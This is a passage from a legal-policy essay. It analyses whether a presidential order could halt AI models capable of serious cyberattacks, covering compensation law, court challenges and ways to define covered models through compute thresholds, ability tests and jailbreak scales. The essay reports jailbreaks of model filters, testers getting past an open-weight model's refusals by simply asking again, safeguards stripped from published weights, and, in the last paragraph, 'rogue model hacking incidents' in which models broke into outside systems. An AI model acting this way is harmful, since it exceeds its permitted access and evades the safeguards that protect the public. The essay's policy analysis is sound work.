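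### Whether the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Whether a shutdown counts as a taking depends partly on whether officials use the property or just stop its owner from using it.

During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close in order to free their workers and equipment for more urgent mining. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken over the mines. But in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Court made the government pay after seizing and running a coal mine to avert a strike.

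The test order is more like the closure of the gold mines. An AI company would keep its model and could still use it internally or improve it. The company could argue that the order destroyed the value of a product that cost billions to develop, and courts weigh such losses along with the owner's reasonable expectations. But the Supreme Court has said that owners of commercial goods should expect new rules that might make those goods worthless. The company's claim would be stronger if officials took a copy of the model for the government's own use while keeping it from the public.

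Customers would have even less chance of compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a contract to buy steel when the government took the steelmaker's entire output. The Court refused to compensate the buyer. A business that built its software on a suspended model would probably get no compensation either.

A successful claim would usually bring money rather than restore the service. The prospect of paying compensation might make a President hesitate before ordering a long halt, but the money would not help a company that needed its model back online within days.

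### Suing over a President's order

Companies normally challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but *Franklin v. Massachusetts* ruled out such challenges to the President's own acts. Census officials had counted federal employees overseas, most of them in the military, as residents of their home states, which cost Massachusetts a seat in Congress. The Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" and that the Commerce Department's count was not final until the President reported it to Congress.

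*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) limited the other ways to challenge a President's actions in court. Workers and politicians had sued to stop the closure of a naval shipyard in Philadelphia, arguing that officials had broken the procedures in a law on military bases. The law left the final choice to the President. The Court held that not every claim that the President exceeded a statute is a constitutional claim, and that judges cannot review a choice that a statute leaves entirely to him.

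Anthropic lost its separation of powers claim partly because of *Dalton*. It argued that Trump had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to order every federal agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had cited procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She could still rule against the agencies that carried out his order, because they had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

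This part of her ruling would only modestly help a President defending the test order. Trump was telling his own agencies what to buy, while the test order would command private companies. If the President issuing it cited no statute, a company could rely directly on *Youngstown*. In that case, the steel owners sued the Commerce Secretary, not Truman, and the Supreme Court decided whether Truman's order was lawful by reviewing the Secretary's power to enforce it.

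If the President cited an existing law such as IEEPA, judges could decide whether that law covered the order, as they did in the tariff case. *Dalton* would be a greater obstacle to a company's challenge under the bare clause, which would leave the finding entirely to the President, and the company might then have only its constitutional claims. The limited clause avoids this by requiring the court to review the evidence.

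Suits against agencies may also restore ordinary administrative review. Lin held that several agencies' decisions to stop using Claude were final actions she could set aside, even though Trump had ordered them. The government could cite Judge Howell's view in the H-1B fee case that agencies merely obeying a proclamation had no real choice. That defence would be weak for the test order, which does not specify how to decide which models qualify. An agency would have to make that decision, and a company could challenge it as arbitrary.

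Developers would be the most effective challengers, because a developer that won could restore its model to all its customers. Businesses such as Legion LegalTech could also sue over lost access, and ordinary users could claim a burden on their speech, as the WeChat users did. But in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally may not block a policy for people who have not sued. A user who sued alone and won might therefore regain only their own access, and a provider might not reopen a service for one person.

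## Whether a class of AI systems can be defined and halted

A company that sued over the test order could argue that nobody knows which models it covers. The order provides no way to determine whether a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and it does not specify who must switch the models off. Entry bans rarely have these problems, because a passport shows a traveller's nationality and a consular officer can refuse the visa.

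### What could take the place of a border

When a developer runs a model only on computers it controls, it can block access to the model much as a border officer can refuse entry. Few companies offer a leading model, so a President could stop most American use of such models by sending those companies a few letters.

But other companies often stand between the developer and the user. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, it restored its own website and apps first, and said that the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow. Hosting companies also run open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. That is about twice what OpenAI's service for software developers was handling at the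 end of March.

| Where an order could apply | What it would stop | How people could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Most use of a closed model | Switch to a rival or an open-weight model |
| Cloud platforms and hosting companies | Much business use of closed and open models | Use a foreign host or a private copy |
| App stores | New downloads of a chatbot's app | Use the provider's website |
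| Payment companies | Paid subscriptions, including to foreign services | Use a free service or pay another way |
| Websites that distribute weights | New downloads from American sites | Use an existing copy or a foreign site |

### The June shutdown

An order that covers only some users also requires the provider to know which users those are. The June 2026 directive applied only to foreign nationals, but the R Street Institute points out that people sign up for an AI service with little more than an email address. Providers don't ask their nationality, and cheap software can hide which country they are in. The directive also did nothing to stop an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner.

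Many users never sign up. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that businesses build models into their own tools, which send requests automatically. To comply while still serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone using those tools, including its customers' employees and contractors, but it suspended access for everyone instead.

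Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Far fewer had access to Mythos, which Anthropic had opened to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, who complained that British companies had been testing "the most advanced AI model on the planet" and hospitals had been piloting it. Anthropic's older models stayed online, so many customers could switch to them.

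Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the open letter against the directive. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding software flaws, and also that the government had taken "the best models away from defenders". The first argument weakens the second, because if other models can find the same flaws, defenders lost little when Fable 5 went offline. The second argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at this work and supplied only for defence.

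In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's case. If officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, a fast, sweeping suspension is "the conservative move", because they can stop the export first and settle the technical questions later. Anthropic can restore a suspended service within a day, but nobody can take back attack code once a hostile spy agency has it. Bracy reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

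Caution is a good reason to stop a system for a few days while experts check the evidence, but it becomes a weaker reason as they learn more. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testers judged both its original and its improved filters extraordinarily strong, yet Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks. Caution is an even weaker reason for the test order, which has no end date, because some doubt about what a model can do will always remain.

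The next order aimed at foreigners might not have to shut out Americans. The law firm Baker McKenzie has advised companies to identify which employees are US nationals, in case a provider can keep serving only them. Providers could also check identities when people sign up, which would be the closest thing to a passport check, but millions of Americans would have to prove their nationality so that the provider could keep foreigners out.

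### Drawing the line at training compute

The test order covers Americans too, so its enforcers would have to classify models rather than people. The simplest way to do this is to count the arithmetic operations, or compute, that a developer used to train each model. Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

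A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token) times the number of tokens in the training data. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its open-weight model GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and the model has about 40 billion active parameters:

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

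That is about one fifteenth of the threshold. With the same training data, GLM-5 would have needed roughly 585 billion active parameters to reach it.

In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a much more capable hacking model. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage that refines a model's abilities. California's law counts post-training towards its 10²⁶ threshold, but if the base model took about as much compute as GLM-5, Z.ai would have had to use nearly 14 times that amount on post-training to reach it.

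The threshold would therefore probably miss GLM-5.3, one of the models the test order is meant to stop, and even a threshold of 10²⁵ might miss it. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned those fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

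The models above a 10²⁶ threshold are probably the leading closed American ones. Their developers rarely publish training compute, but outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The threshold would cover such models regardless of how good they were at hacking or how well their developers guarded them.

LawAI, the research group behind the 2024 survey of existing powers, warned California that a compute threshold would cover some large models that turn out to be harmless. It would also miss smaller models that become more dangerous as training methods improve, developers distil stronger models, and models spend more compute on each answer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. Officials can use a compute threshold to decide which new models to test first, but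 it is a poor basis for deciding which ones to halt.

### Drawing the line at measured ability

The test order defines its class by ability, which is much closer to the danger but harder to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute uses two kinds of test, which it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. In the other, a model must attack a simulated computer network on its own. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

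An official enforcing the test order would have to decide whether that counts as a serious cyberattack. AISI could not tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they cannot sustain a long plan. Its networks also have no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than many real targets. But AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do.

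Officials would also have to decide whether to test a model with its filters on or off. Fable 5 might belong to the class when tested without filters, even though the public cannot normally use its most dangerous abilities. If officials tested it with filters on, a single jailbreak could immediately put it in the class. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, and warned in June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

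A workable rule would have to distinguish minor jailbreaks from serious ones. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion would have helped Anthropic in June, since weaker models could do the same things. Officials would have good reason to write their own scale rather than rely on one that developers designed.

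Ability thresholds also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI found that the best models were gaining about 14 points a year on its general capability index. At that rate, in about seven months the best models would be 8 points above a threshold set at the level of today's best model. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The class would keep growing and would soon include cheap, ordinary models. Covering them may be right if the danger stays the same, but officials would need to raise the threshold if software became harder to attack.

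The government has been building a test of this kind in secret. Under Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must do on a classified benchmark to count as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy has some value because developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen.

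It also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order gives no public definition of a covered model and that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. It recommends involving federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown to the public.

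A secret threshold does limited harm in a voluntary review because the label leads only to a request for early access. Under the test order, a company could lose its product without learning the score behind the decision. Courts that expect the government to disclose its unclassified evidence would probably want at least a summary of the results.

### Naming developers, uses or users

In 2025 Dean Ball, who later co-wrote *Kicking the Tires*, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Anthropic proposed transparency rules that year for companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital, according to PPC Land (2026). An accountant can check those figures, and they work well for deciding which companies must report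 on safety. But a halt based on them would take a company's harmless models offline along with the dangerous one.

Naming individual models, as Lutnick did, leaves no doubt about what an order covers. But officials must act again for each new model, and a company singled out this way will suspect a grudge. A published ability test would help allay that suspicion, because anyone could ask why a rival's model with the same score was still online.

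Others would regulate what people do with AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bracy that governments should address the harms that result from AI, sector by sector. Trump's June order does some of this by telling prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking. Anthropic also restricts uses one request at a time. When its filters block a question to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Restricting uses this way is difficult because a programmer checking their own code for flaws may type exactly what an attacker would type about someone else's.

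Approving users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, avoids this difficulty and is the method most like Section 212(f), which also sorts people. A narrower version of the test order could also avoid it by exempting approved organisations. The government would then need fair rules for approving them, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the June order has no public criteria for its "trusted partners".

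### What a halt cannot reach

None of these definitions would help much once a model's weights are public. AISI explains that the developer can then no longer monitor or ban users, and that anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards. AISI's testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. When it occasionally refused a task, they asked again. A President could order American hosting companies to drop such a model, but that would mostly affect their business customers, and an attacker with a private copy could keep using it.

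Any halt to an open-weight model should come before its developer publishes the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai chose to do this, and no American official had the power to extend the delay. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not yet cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

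How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, and measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The gap in hacking ability may be wider. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had made their own estimates earlier in the year.

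| Source | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best available since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
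| Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

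If open-weight models stayed six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, one as good as Mythos 5 would appear around the turn of the year. AISI is not sure the gap will stay that short, because closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026 that open ones may struggle to repeat. Even if the gap widens, halting a closed model would probably delay the spread of its abilities by months rather than years.

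Those months could be valuable if defenders used them to fix vulnerable software. They would work faster with the halted model, which is a strong reason to exempt them. Once open-weight models had caught up, the test order would do more harm than good. It would still keep ordinary Americans from using a closed model whose developer can monitor for misuse, while criminals used an open model that nobody monitored. Businesses might also switch to open models. According to an article in War on the Rocks, every unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes customers towards cheaper Chinese ones.

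The test order would also leave a developer free to use a dangerous model internally, because it suspends only public access. A model could break into outside systems while its developer was still testing it, and the Center for American Progress cites "recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents" as a reason for new rules. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend internal use, but officials would first have to know that the model existed and what it could do.
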